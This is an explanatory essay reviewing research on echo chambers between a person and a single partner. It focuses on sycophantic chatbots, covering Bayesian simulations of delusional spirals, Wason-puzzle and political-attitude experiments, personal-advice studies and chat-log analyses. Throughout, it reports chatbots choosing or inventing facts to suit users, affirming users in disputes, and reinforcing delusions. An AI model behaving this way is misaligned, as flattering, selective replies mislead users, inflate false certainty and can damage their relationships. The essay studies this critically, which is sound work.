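In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose described a habit she called co-rumination, in which friends keep returning to the same problems, speculate about them and dwell on how bad they feel. She surveyed 608 schoolchildren and found that those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety.

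A single survey can't establish which came first, so Rose and two colleagues followed 813 students for about six months. They reported in 2007 that girls who co-ruminated more had larger increases in both these symptoms and the quality of their friendships. For boys, only the friendships improved. This is evidence about mood more than belief, so it bears on premise 2 only indirectly. But it suggests that a conversation can feel supportive and strengthen a relationship while making one of the people in it worse off.

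The economist Canice Prendergast published a mathematical model of "yes men" in 1993. In it, a manager wants accurate information but can't check a worker's report against the truth, so she compares it with her own impression and pays more when the two are close. The worker has done some research and has a rough idea of what she thinks. If his research points to sales of 60 and he suspects she expects 100, he may earn the most by reporting 80.

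In this model, a worker flatters a manager who doesn't want flattery because of how she pays him. Raising his bonus makes him work harder on his research, but also gives him a stronger reason to shade the result toward her opinion. A manager who understands this will discount his report, but she still learns less than she would from an honest one. If she doesn't understand it, she will mistake her own opinion, repeated back to her, for independent support. The model is based on assumptions about pay, not observations of real offices, so it can explain why such agreement is misleading but not how often it misleads.

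The most severe form is *folie à deux*, in which one person develops a delusion and someone close to them comes to share it. The French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described it in 1877. In 1995 José Silveira and Mary Seeman reviewed 61 published cases. About nine in ten of the pairs were married couples, siblings, or a parent and child, and about two thirds were socially isolated.

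Psychiatrists traditionally held that the second person recovers once the two are apart, and the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual ICD-10 described that person's delusions as usually disappearing on separation. Some people give up the belief soon after they move away, which suggests that the partner was sustaining it, but others keep it until they receive antipsychotic medication, or turn out to have a psychotic illness of their own. The person in whom the delusion began generally needs treatment whether or not the pair separates.

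*Folie à deux* is the clearest evidence that one partner can drastically change what the other believes. But it is rare, and doctors tend to write up their most striking cases. Many of the people who took on a delusion were already vulnerable, for example because of dementia or depression. The person who had the delusion first also presses it on the other, rather than just agreeing with them. Daniel is more like the person who had the idea first, and psychiatrists have written much less about how a partner's agreement affects that person.

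### Conversations that open minds

One-to-one conversation can also weaken opinions. In deep canvassing, a campaigner visits a voter at home, asks about the voter's own experiences, listens without judging and tells a personal story in return. A celebrated early paper on the method, published in *Science* in 2014, reported lasting effects, but the journal retracted it the next year after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found irregularities in the data.

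Broockman and Kalla then ran their own experiment with 501 voters in Miami. After conversations of about ten minutes, voters felt roughly ten points warmer toward transgender people on a 100-point scale, and the change was still measurable three months later. In 2020 Kalla and Broockman reported three more experiments, on transgender rights and immigration, with almost 7,000 voters. The effects were smaller but lasted for months. The researchers found no effect when canvassers relied on arguments and didn't exchange personal stories with voters.

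Conversations between supporters of opposing parties have had more mixed results. Erik Santoro and Broockman paired American strangers for video calls in experiments published in 2022. Pairs who described their perfect day to each other felt much warmer toward the other party afterward, though the warmth faded over the following months. Pairs who discussed why they supported their own party felt no different.

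These results don't conflict with the rest of the evidence on pairs. Deep canvassers are warm toward voters, which people often equate with agreeing, but they don't endorse what voters say, and they tell them a story they haven't heard.

### What decides the direction

Koriat (2015) gave pairs some questions that most people answer correctly and some that most people get wrong. Discussion amplified the tendency individuals already had, so pairs did better than individuals on the first kind and worse on the second. Discussion also had a larger effect than adopting the more confident partner's answer, perhaps because the partners were exchanging arguments. Two people who share a mild suspicion are therefore likely to be more convinced of it after talking, even if both argue honestly.

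A partner who shares a person's bias does little to correct it. In one of four studies by Minson (2011), long-term dance partners estimated the scores they would receive. Both members of a pair tended to overrate their performance, and estimating together made them no more accurate. In other pairs, people yielded more to their partner's estimate and became more accurate when they asked for the reasons behind it than when they explained their own.

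Something similar may happen when people think alone. Min (2005), in *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification*, found that simply thinking about a topic made people's attitudes slightly more extreme, while analysing the reasons for their attitudes made them slightly less extreme.

Premise 2 is false as stated, so the argument that a one-person echo chamber is harmless fails. A single partner can make a person surer of an opinion and less willing to listen to others, and in rare cases can lead someone to share a delusion. The effects in most of the experiments were small, and they came from strangers who talked for a few minutes. The pairs in the reports of *folie à deux* had usually lived together for years with little other company. Daniel needs a partner to give him information he doesn't have, such as the date the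 phone company first switched the mast on. He is more likely to get it by asking why the other person doubts him than by explaining his theory again.

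## How repeated agreement produces certainty

Most of the experiments on pairs lasted minutes, so they can't show what happens to someone who hears agreement every evening for months. Researchers have used mathematical models to work out what could happen. A model can show whether false certainty requires a foolish user, a dishonest partner or a crowd, though it can't establish how real people behave.

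Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) present the model closest to Daniel's situation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They wanted to explain reports of people becoming convinced of outlandish ideas in long chatbot conversations. Their simulated user is an ideal reasoner who makes no logical mistakes, doesn't want flattery, and changes her mind exactly as much as she thinks the evidence warrants.

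### One round of the conversation

Suppose Daniel is such a reasoner. The mast is in fact harmless, but he is trying to decide whether it causes headaches. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. Daniel voices a view. He picks it at random, in proportion to what he currently believes. If he is 70 percent sure that the mast is to blame, he blames it in about 70 percent of rounds and defends it in the rest.
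2. The chatbot privately draws some relevant facts, two in the simulations. Each fact points toward one answer without proving it, and the chatbot doesn't know which answer is right.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. An impartial reply passes on one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply is whichever claim would most strengthen the view Daniel has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
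4. Daniel updates his belief, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate is the chance that any given reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues suggest that 50 to 70 percent is roughly realistic, based on a test of leading models. The realistic figure may be lower, because models in that test gave up a correct answer only about 15 percent of the time.

The chatbot in this model validates whatever Daniel said last, without trying to convince him of anything. If his confidence in the false answer keeps rising anyway, he is in a delusional spiral. Chandra and colleagues call the spiral catastrophic if he reaches 99 percent confidence within 100 rounds. That level of confidence represents the point at which a person might act dangerously on the belief.

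### From 50 percent to 99 percent

Daniel updates by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. He multiplies his current odds by the number of times likelier the new fact would be if the mast were harmful than if it were harmless. In the simulations, three fifths of the facts point toward the right answer and two fifths toward the wrong one. A fact that points to harm is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the mast really is harmful (3/5 divided by 2/5), so it multiplies his odds by 1.5. (The paper's own illustration, about vaccines, labels the facts the other way round from its simulations. The numbers here follow the simulations.)

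Daniel starts at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1. One fact against the mast takes him to 60 percent, three take him to 77 percent and six to 92 percent. Eleven take him to 98.9 percent, just short of the threshold, and the twelfth takes him past it, to odds of about 130 to 1. A fact in the mast's favour cancels one against it, so to pass the threshold he needs 12 more facts against the mast than for it.

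With an impartial chatbot, only 40 percent of the facts he hears will point to harm, so his belief will tend to move toward the truth. The chance that the facts pointing to harm ever outnumber the others by 12 is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8 percent.

Now suppose the chatbot is a factual sycophant, which states only true facts but picks the one that best supports what Daniel has just said. When he blames the mast, both of its facts point the other way in 36 percent of rounds (3/5 times 3/5). In the other 64 percent, it has a true fact that supports his false view. When he defends the mast, it contradicts him only if both facts point to harm, which happens in 16 percent of rounds.

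What this does to him depends on what he already believes. At 50 percent, he voices each view equally often, so he hears a fact against the mast in 40 percent of rounds, just as he would from an impartial chatbot. At 90 percent he hears one in about 59 percent of rounds. The tipping point is about 71 percent confidence. Above it, the next fact is more likely than not to point the wrong way, and three unlucky facts at the start are enough to put him there. If the conversation could go on forever, about 15 percent of ideal reasoners in his position would become 99 percent sure of something false without hearing a single lie. (This figure follows from the paper's settings for a chatbot that is always sycophantic. The simulations stop after 100 rounds, so fewer users would get that far.)

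### Truthful chatbots and warned users

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 sycophancy rates, from zero to 100 percent. They first paired naive users, who assume the chatbot is impartial, with a chatbot that fabricates. At a sycophancy rate of 100 percent, half of these users spiralled into the false belief. The other half became just as sure of the truth, with equally little justification, because no real facts reached any of the users. Even at a rate of 10 percent, users spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot.

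Some of this damage could have come from the falsehoods rather than the agreement. To separate the two, the researchers simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of what the user thought. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every rate above zero. Sycophantic falsehoods become more one-sided as the user grows surer, unlike random ones.

Making the chatbot factual reduced spirals among naive users but didn't eliminate them. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic helped a great deal, though they didn't know how often it was and had to estimate this from its replies. When a fabricating chatbot was sycophantic between 10 and 50 percent of the time, warned users still spiralled more often than they did with an impartial one. Their risk fell at rates of 60 percent and above.

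The risk fell because constant agreement is easy to detect. Suppose a warned user blames the mast in five rounds and defends it in five others. An always-sycophantic fabricator agrees with her all ten times, which an impartial chatbot would do in fewer than one in a thousand such conversations. She concludes that its replies depend on what she says rather than on the mast, so she stops learning from them and her belief stays near 50 percent. A factual sycophant is harder to detect because it can report only facts and sometimes has to disagree. It would agree with her about 74 percent of the time, which an impartial chatbot could also do by chance. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is why warned users were more vulnerable to the factual sycophant than to the fabricator.

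The paper's title exaggerates the danger to warned users with the phrase "even in ideal Bayesians." Someone who starts at 50 percent and correctly understands where her evidence comes from can reach 99 percent confidence in a falsehood at most about one time in 99, averaged over all the chatbots she considered possible. This mathematical limit applies to any ideal reasoner. The large effects in the simulations occurred among users who didn't know that the chatbot was selecting or inventing its facts. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny increase in risk matters when a billion people are exposed. That is a good reason for a health ministry to worry, but a weaker one for Daniel.

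*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result with a different model, in which two users lean in opposite directions and the chatbot slants its advice toward each one's leaning. If both users correctly subtract the slant, the advice brings them closer together, because they are responding to the same facts. Suppose their estimates are 20 points apart and each gives the advice half the weight. If they discount the slant correctly, the gap shrinks to 10 points on average. If each overlooks 5 points of slant, it shrinks only to 15. They move apart only if each overlooks more than 10 points. So even a sycophantic chatbot can improve its users' beliefs if they discount enough of the slant. Real people are less consistent than either model assumes, and some keep trusting a chatbot that they know is flattering them.

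### Evidence made from the user's own guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes the underlying mistake more generally. A user tells the chatbot his hypothesis. An unbiased chatbot would ignore it and draw examples from the world as it is, but a sycophantic one draws them from the world as it would be if the hypothesis were true. The user then treats these examples as independent evidence, although the chatbot based them on his hypothesis.

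Batista and Griffiths prove that when a chatbot gives people examples that fit their hypotheses, the average belief of a large population doesn't change. If 30 in 100 people favour a hypothesis before talking to the chatbot, about 30 will favour it afterward. But each person becomes steadily surer of a hypothesis as they keep hearing examples that fit it, so the population becomes more certain without learning anything. Chandra and colleagues' naive users showed the same pattern when the chatbot always fabricated. They began undecided and all became confident, half of them in the truth and half in the falsehood.

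Batista and Griffiths also tested the idea on 557 people, using a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The real rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people think of something narrower, such as "increases by 2." In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-5.1) their guess and how sure they were of it. After each of the first two guesses, the chatbot showed them another sequence that fit the real rule. The researchers varied how it chose these sequences.

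| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As it liked (default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A person who guesses that the rule is "increases by 2" learns nothing from 8, 10, 12. A sequence that doesn't fit the guess, such as 2, 8, 14, rules it out, though it may suggest another wrong one, such as "goes up in equal steps." Random even numbers rule out many wrong guesses at once, which may be why they worked best. The large fall in confidence was mostly good, because most of these people were wrong and had begun to realise it.

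The default chatbot's result is the most worrying. Participants who used it did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses, even though it had no instructions to agree with people. For a fifth group, the researchers instructed the chatbot to praise participants enthusiastically but gave it no instructions about sequences. In this group, 11.8 percent found the rule, twice the default chatbot's figure. With only about a hundred people in each group, that difference could be chance, but it suggests that the selection of examples, rather than the friendly tone, kept people from finding the rule.

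The difference in how often people discovered the rule, between those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed and those whose guesses it contradicted, could easily have been luck, although the difference in their confidence could not. About 16 percent of the people who saw random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, so the two groups' average ratings may describe somewhat different kinds of people. The task also took only about five minutes and involved a rule about even numbers, which people don't care deeply about. Still, people became surer of a wrong answer without a crowd agreeing with them.

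### The same error in a crowd

Ruth can reach the same false certainty in another way. Suppose one of her neighbours notices that her headaches stop when she goes on holiday, and 12 people in the group post about it in their own words. If the observation is as strong as one of the facts in the simulation, it should raise Ruth's confidence from 50 percent to 60 percent, however many people repeat it. But if she counts each post as a separate observation, her confidence rises to 99.2 percent, the same as Daniel's after 12 confirmations.

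People do treat repeated information as if it were independent evidence, as *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) showed by paying students to estimate unknown quantities. In one task, four computers made independent estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. Some students saw these four numbers. Others saw the first computer's 12, then the average of 12 and each of the other three estimates: 10.5, 11 and 6. The instructions explained exactly how the computers had produced the averages, so these students could have worked backward to the original numbers. A student who took the four messages at face value would have answered 9.88, because every message included the 12.

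Enke and Zimmermann scored the students from 0 (fully corrected for the overlap) to 1 (didn't correct at all). The median student who saw the overlapping messages scored 0.68. Most students either corrected well or barely corrected at all. The error nearly disappeared when the researchers cut the task to two messages, and it became much rarer when students saw the overlapping and independent messages side by side. The students could do the arithmetic but hadn't noticed that they needed to. Ruth's task is harder than theirs because nobody tells her which posts share a source.

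Daniel's task may not be easier, even though he knows that everything he hears comes from a single chatbot. He would also have to notice that it is choosing its facts to suit him or repeating his own suspicion in different words.

People in a crowd can go wrong by choosing whom to listen to, as well as by counting copies. In *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers*, Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch (2018) simulated networks of up to 1,000 agents, all estimating the same number. Each agent began with five noisy readings of the number. The agents then honestly shared their estimates and updated by Bayes' rule. However, each agent listened only to others whose estimates were reasonably close to its own, and the surer it became, the closer they had to be.

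Most agents moved toward the true value, but some settled on a wrong one, surrounded by others who agreed with them, and became highly confident. This happened more in larger networks, where even an agent with an extreme view could find others who shared it. When a fifth of the population were agents who deliberately sought out others with different views, linked agents' beliefs were only about 2 percent less alike. Broadcasting the true answer to everyone at intervals worked better, particularly early on, but some agents never accepted it.

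The "rational agents" in the title are not fully rational. The researchers built in a rule that agents ignore people who disagree with them, on the grounds that real people prefer congenial sources and can't reopen every question forever. The agents also treat every estimate they hear as new evidence, even when it may reflect estimates they have already counted. The model therefore shows that echo chambers can form without any lying and with only a mild preference for agreement, but it doesn't show that flawless reasoners would form them.

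In the model's small networks, agents who would listen only to very similar views often found too few others to listen to, and their confidence grew less. A group can reinforce a belief only if enough of its members share it. If Daniel came to believe that the mast was sending him messages through his toaster, he might search for a long time for a group that shared this belief, but a sycophantic chatbot could agree with him the same evening. Ruth's group may reinforce a popular mistake more than a chatbot does, but the chatbot may be the only source of reinforcement for an unusual one.

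### Two feedback loops

Social media feeds also adapt to what people do, although Au Yeung and colleagues describe them as largely one-way, in contrast to the two-way influence between a user and a chatbot. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), researchers ran automated accounts and found that the videos an account watched changed what TikTok showed it next. Watching only part of a video had little effect. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) had its accounts skip unwanted videos after a second or two, because lingering would have signalled interest. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, the accounts that people followed because of the algorithm continued to shape their feeds.

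The two loops differ in the information each system receives. A feed mostly tracks what holds Daniel's attention. If he watches an engineer's video about phone masts to the end just to scoff at it, the platform may show him more engineers. A chatbot receives his opinion in words, along with his reasons and doubts. When he mentions that his sister's headaches began before the mast went up, the chatbot can immediately suggest why that doesn't count. A feed could only show him a post that somebody had already written, and it can't detect that he has this doubt.

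The two kinds of echo chamber also differ in speed. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that TikTok's recommendations became more personalized over time but did not reflect what users had just done. A chatbot can respond to Daniel's latest message in its next sentence.

A chatbot can also draw on what it learned about a user weeks ago. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects agreement in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, the study of 38 people's chat histories that MIT EECS described. They gave each model a short profile of the user, like the ones that chatbots with a memory feature keep. Agreement in personal advice rose by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent in GPT-4.1 Mini. It did not change measurably in GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the study, so a memory doesn't have to make a chatbot more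 agreeable. The models reflected users' political views more closely only when they had worked out those views. GPT-4.1 Mini worked them out at least fairly accurately for 71 percent of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 percent.

Two studies have looked for a feedback loop between a chatbot and its user. In one, *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a language model play a paranoid user and another play the chatbot, in 300 conversations of ten turns each. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that a chatbot can adapt to a paranoid user in unhelpful ways, but not that a human would respond as the simulated user did.

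*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from chat logs donated by nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, and the researchers estimated how each side's messages affected later ones. A statistical model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot merely echoed the user.

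The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but brief, falling by half in about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted nearly twice as long. The largest influence overall was the chatbot's on itself. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, and this effect took about two and a half turns to fall by half. A chatbot that has once agreed with Daniel about the mast may keep agreeing partly because it agreed before, even on evenings when he has doubts.

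Mehta and colleagues point out that one message can predict another without causing it. The 19 people were also an extreme group, drawn largely from a support network for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. The study therefore shows what the loop looks like in severe cases, but not how common those cases are.

A feed does respond to its user, then, but more slowly than a chatbot and with less information about what the user believes. This advantage of the feed shrinks when we consider Ruth's whole evening, because she also posts her theory, and within minutes other members have read it, added details and answered her doubts. Her group forms a conversational loop much like Daniel's, except that its members have their own opinions and may eventually get tired of hers.

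### What the models leave out

Chandra and colleagues' simulated user hears about the mast only from the chatbot. But premise 3 of the argument for private echo chambers is that Daniel stays in ordinary contact with other people, and the same arithmetic shows roughly how much contact he needs. Once he is almost certain that the mast is to blame, a factual sycophant gives him a fact that supports this belief in 64 percent of rounds and a fact against it in 36 percent, which moves him an average of 0.28 steps per round in the wrong direction. An impartial outside fact, such as something his sister happens to mention, moves him back an average of 0.2 steps. He therefore needs about 1.4 outside facts for each one from the chatbot to keep his belief from growing stronger. If the chatbot always fabricates, he needs five.

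This is manageable for someone who asks about the mast once a week, but much harder for someone who exchanges 50 messages about it in an evening. It also assumes that he trusts his sister as much as he trusts the chatbot.

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds outside evidence to a related model. In this version, a user's belief tends to drift back toward its usual level, while the chatbot's agreement pushes it away. The strength of the push is the chatbot's tendency to echo multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. If the push is weaker than the drift, the belief settles. If the push is above a threshold, the belief moves to one extreme or the other and stays there. Because the two factors multiply, a user who is indifferent to flattery is safe even with a very sycophantic chatbot. Strong, genuine evidence can still dislodge an extreme belief,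 though this is harder when the chatbot cherry-picks true facts. The researchers chose the model's numbers and didn't measure them in people, so the model can't be used to find any particular person's threshold. It does suggest a test that Daniel could try. He could open several fresh conversations, lean slightly toward a different answer in each, and see whether the chatbot's evidence changes sides with him.

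Users can check what a chatbot tells them, but they may not check the right things. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models a user who can look up the truth after hearing an answer. If surprising answers are what prompt her to check, and the company advertises its chatbot as highly accurate, the company does best when nearly all the chatbot's answers lean toward what she already thought. Agreement rarely surprises people, so they are least likely to check answers that agree with them.

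The simulated user also has a perfect memory. If a tenth of Daniel's accumulated evidence faded before each new fact arrived, his confidence would level off at 98.3 percent, the equivalent of ten confirmations, and never reach the threshold, even if every fact confirmed his belief. Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as the most resistant user possible, but a forgetful or stubborn person may be harder to mislead despite reasoning worse.

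Every simulated conversation continues for 100 rounds, while real people can stop. Someone who asks three questions about the mast and closes the window can't get past 77 percent, even if the chatbot agrees every time. A person who has become certain might also lose interest in asking. Or he might enjoy the agreement and come back for more, in which case the people who talk longest would be the most misled.

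## Experiments with chatbots that agree

The simulated users in these models follow fixed rules. Real people get bored, notice flattery and sometimes resist persuasion, so premise 2 also needs testing on them. Three teams have tested it on about 7,200 people in total, and their results appear to conflict. Two found that agreeable chatbots made people surer of themselves. The third found that people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after talking to a chatbot that mostly agreed with each of them.

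### Gun control and other political arguments

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments on divisive political topics, with 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, talked briefly with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then gave both ratings again.

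One group talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their views. Another talked to one instructed to question those views and offer other perspectives. A third group used the default chatbot. The remaining participants chatted about owning dogs and cats, which showed how much people's ratings would change without a political conversation.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. On a scale from 0 to 100, the change in extremity would move someone from 80 to just under 83. The disagreeable chatbot left people 2.28 points less extreme, and also less certain, than those who had talked about pets. The default chatbot did not measurably change how extreme people were, although the researchers had expected it to.

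A single chatbot's agreement can therefore shift a political attitude within minutes, contrary to premise 2. But in this experiment, the researchers had to ask the chatbot to agree.

The second experiment, with 1,019 participants and GPT-5, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 participants, distinguished between supplying facts that support the user's view and simply telling the user that the view makes sense. Rathje and colleagues used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to set up agreeable and disagreeable chatbots that did or didn't supply facts.

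People who had talked to an agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme views than people who had talked to a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

This fits the research on groups, where arguments tended to have larger effects than social comparison. It also fits Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, where the choice of examples seemed to do more harm than enthusiastic praise. It could give premise 2 some support, since a chatbot that told Daniel only that his worry was understandable might leave his beliefs about the mast roughly unchanged, but Daniel asks for reasons and his chatbot provides them.

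Participants regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They had good reason to suspect the disagreeable ones, which had instructions to challenge them, but they failed to notice that the agreeable ones were biased in their favour. The agreeable chatbots also strengthened participants' belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. If Daniel reacts the same way, he will trust a source that agrees with him more than one that doesn't, which would be a small step from an epistemic bubble toward an echo chamber.

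### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng and colleagues studied personal advice, where a chatbot usually hears only the user's side of the story. Their figure for how much more often models affirm users' actions than humans do, 49 percent, is easy to misread, because it is a gap in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39 percent of the time. The 11 models ranged from 38 to 55 points above that, as The Decoder reports. On average they endorsed the user's action about 87 percent of the time, more than twice as often as people did. (These rates count only answers that clearly took a side. For a typical model, that was fewer than a third of its 3,027 answers.)

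The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured how such answers affect the people who receive them. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from the same forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or said they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it.

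People who discussed a real conflict with the affirming chatbot rated how right they were at about 5.2 out of 7, compared with about 4.2 for those who used the disapproving one. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was about 4.4, compared with 4.9. The imagined disputes produced larger differences in how right people felt, of 2.0 and 1.5 points. In letters to the other person in the dispute, three quarters of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received approval.

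In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that the reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI system. People trusted the supposed human more, but the label made no measurable difference to how approval affected their judgement. If people cared less about a program's approval than a person's, evidence about pairs of humans might overstate a chatbot's influence. This result makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the supposed human was a stranger, not a friend.

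A warm, human-like tone made no measurable difference to people's judgements either. The content of the replies may have mattered more, since affirming replies were less likely to mention how the other person might see things. Suppose Daniel asks his chatbot about a row with his sister over the mast. If the chatbot sides with him and he never apologises, he may lose touch with her, and premise 3 depends on people like her who could have corrected him.

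### Thirty decisions

The economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested a much wider range of questions in their October 2026 paper, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on taste or conscience, such as how to divide $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Most of the decisions could affect how much participants earned.

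Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. This was either a default chatbot, which the researchers designed to resemble ChatGPT, or the same chatbot with an added instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. Each participant made several decisions under all three conditions.

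Suppose some people lean toward sending the stranger a lot and others toward sending very little. If agreement pushes people further the way they already lean, the two groups' average choices should be further apart after a chat than without one, which Conlon and Schwardmann call divergence. If the averages are closer together, the groups' choices have converged.

The default chatbot was clearly sycophantic. About 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and 38 percent opposed it. Even so, it narrowed the gap between the two groups' choices by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Without a chat, the gap was about 1.03 standard deviations. Both groups moved by similar amounts, and people also became somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

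One participant was leaning toward signing up for a lot of paid work counting the 1s in tables of numbers. The default chatbot said this would bring in more money but warned that 20 tables in a row might get tedious. The participant signed up for 10. Advice can thus favour the user's leaning overall and still include a reason to hold back.

With the extra instruction, supporting considerations rose to 77 percent of the total and the convergence almost disappeared. Choices were only 0.03 standard deviations closer than without a chat, a difference that could easily have been chance. So sycophancy pushed people apart only enough to cancel the convergence. The margin of error allows for a divergence of at most about 0.04 standard deviations.

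The more sycophantic chatbot made people surer of their original leaning without making their choices more extreme. The researchers also asked participants how sure they were that the best choice lay on one side of a dividing line, such as above or below $1.50 for the gift to the stranger. The more sycophantic chatbot moved the two groups 0.12 standard deviations further apart on this measure. This result matters for Daniel because a delusional spiral consists of rising confidence, and his opinion of the mast may not have changed since March.

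Conlon and Schwardmann had also asked 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the default chatbot's effect. About 82 percent expected choices to diverge, and only 10 percent expected convergence as large as the experiment found. The experts had read a definition of sycophancy and answered questions about it just before making this prediction, which may have made them more pessimistic. Most of those who predicted convergence thought flattery would backfire. That explanation seems wrong, because more flattery should then have produced more convergence, and it produced less.

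### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Subject | Chatbot | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Political issues | Instructed to agree | A chat about pets | Attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain |
| Rathje and colleagues | Political issues | Default | A chat about pets | No measurable change in extremity |
| Cheng and colleagues | Real personal conflicts | Affirming | A disapproving chatbot | People felt about 1 point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale |
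| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decisions, many about money | Default | No chat | Choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | The same 30 decisions | Instructed to build confidence | No chat | No measurable change in choices, but confidence 0.12 standard deviations further apart |

An experiment that compares an agreeable chatbot with a critical one can't show which of the two changed people's minds. In the real conflicts, people rated themselves at 5.2 for being in the right after talking to the affirming chatbot and at 4.2 after talking to the disapproving one. If they would have said 5.1 without talking to anyone, the disapproving chatbot lowered their rating by 0.9 and the affirming one barely changed it. But if they would have said 4.3, most of the difference came from the affirming chatbot raising their rating.

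Conlon and Schwardmann raise this objection, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They had found that people often read replies meant to be neutral as approval. A control group that thought about the conflict without a chatbot would have avoided this problem.

The comparison with a critical chatbot is still useful to a company deciding how its product should answer, and it shows what Daniel is missing if he could have had a franker adviser. But testing the claim that a private echo chamber is harmless requires comparing people who use an agreeable chatbot with people who don't. The group that talked about pets provides better evidence for that comparison, and it suggests that a chatbot instructed to agree does a small amount of harm in one sitting.

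The experiments also differed in how sycophantic their chatbots were. Cheng and colleagues report that their affirming chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. The more sycophantic chatbot in the 30-decision experiment was well beyond the normal range. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including products current in September 2026, and none was as sycophantic as that chatbot. But all of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average, and about a quarter were more sycophantic than the experiment's default chatbot.

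The subject of the conversation may also matter. Few people have settled views about how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, so a chatbot can easily mention something they haven't considered. But many people have heard the main arguments about gun control for years and may see their position as part of who they are. When the subject is a quarrel, nearly all the chatbot's information about it comes from the person who wants its support.

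Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects closer to people's identities. Their data offer only weak evidence of this. Choices converged less on moral questions than on others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Daniel's question falls between these cases. The mast's safety is a matter of public fact, like a tax rate, but after months of suspicion he is as invested in the answer as someone in a quarrel.

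The experiments also measured different outcomes. Political attitudes and feelings of being in the right were measured with ratings, which can change without affecting what a person does. The 30-decision experiment measured choices, many with money at stake, and agreement affected those less than it affected confidence. If the researchers had measured only confidence, their results for the more sycophantic chatbot would have looked much more like those of the other two teams.

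People's views can also converge without all becoming more accurate. If Daniel blames the mast and his sister doesn't, a chatbot that brings their views closer together makes him more accurate and her less so. Only seven of the 30 decisions had a correct answer, so the evidence that the default chatbot improved people's judgement comes mainly from those seven.

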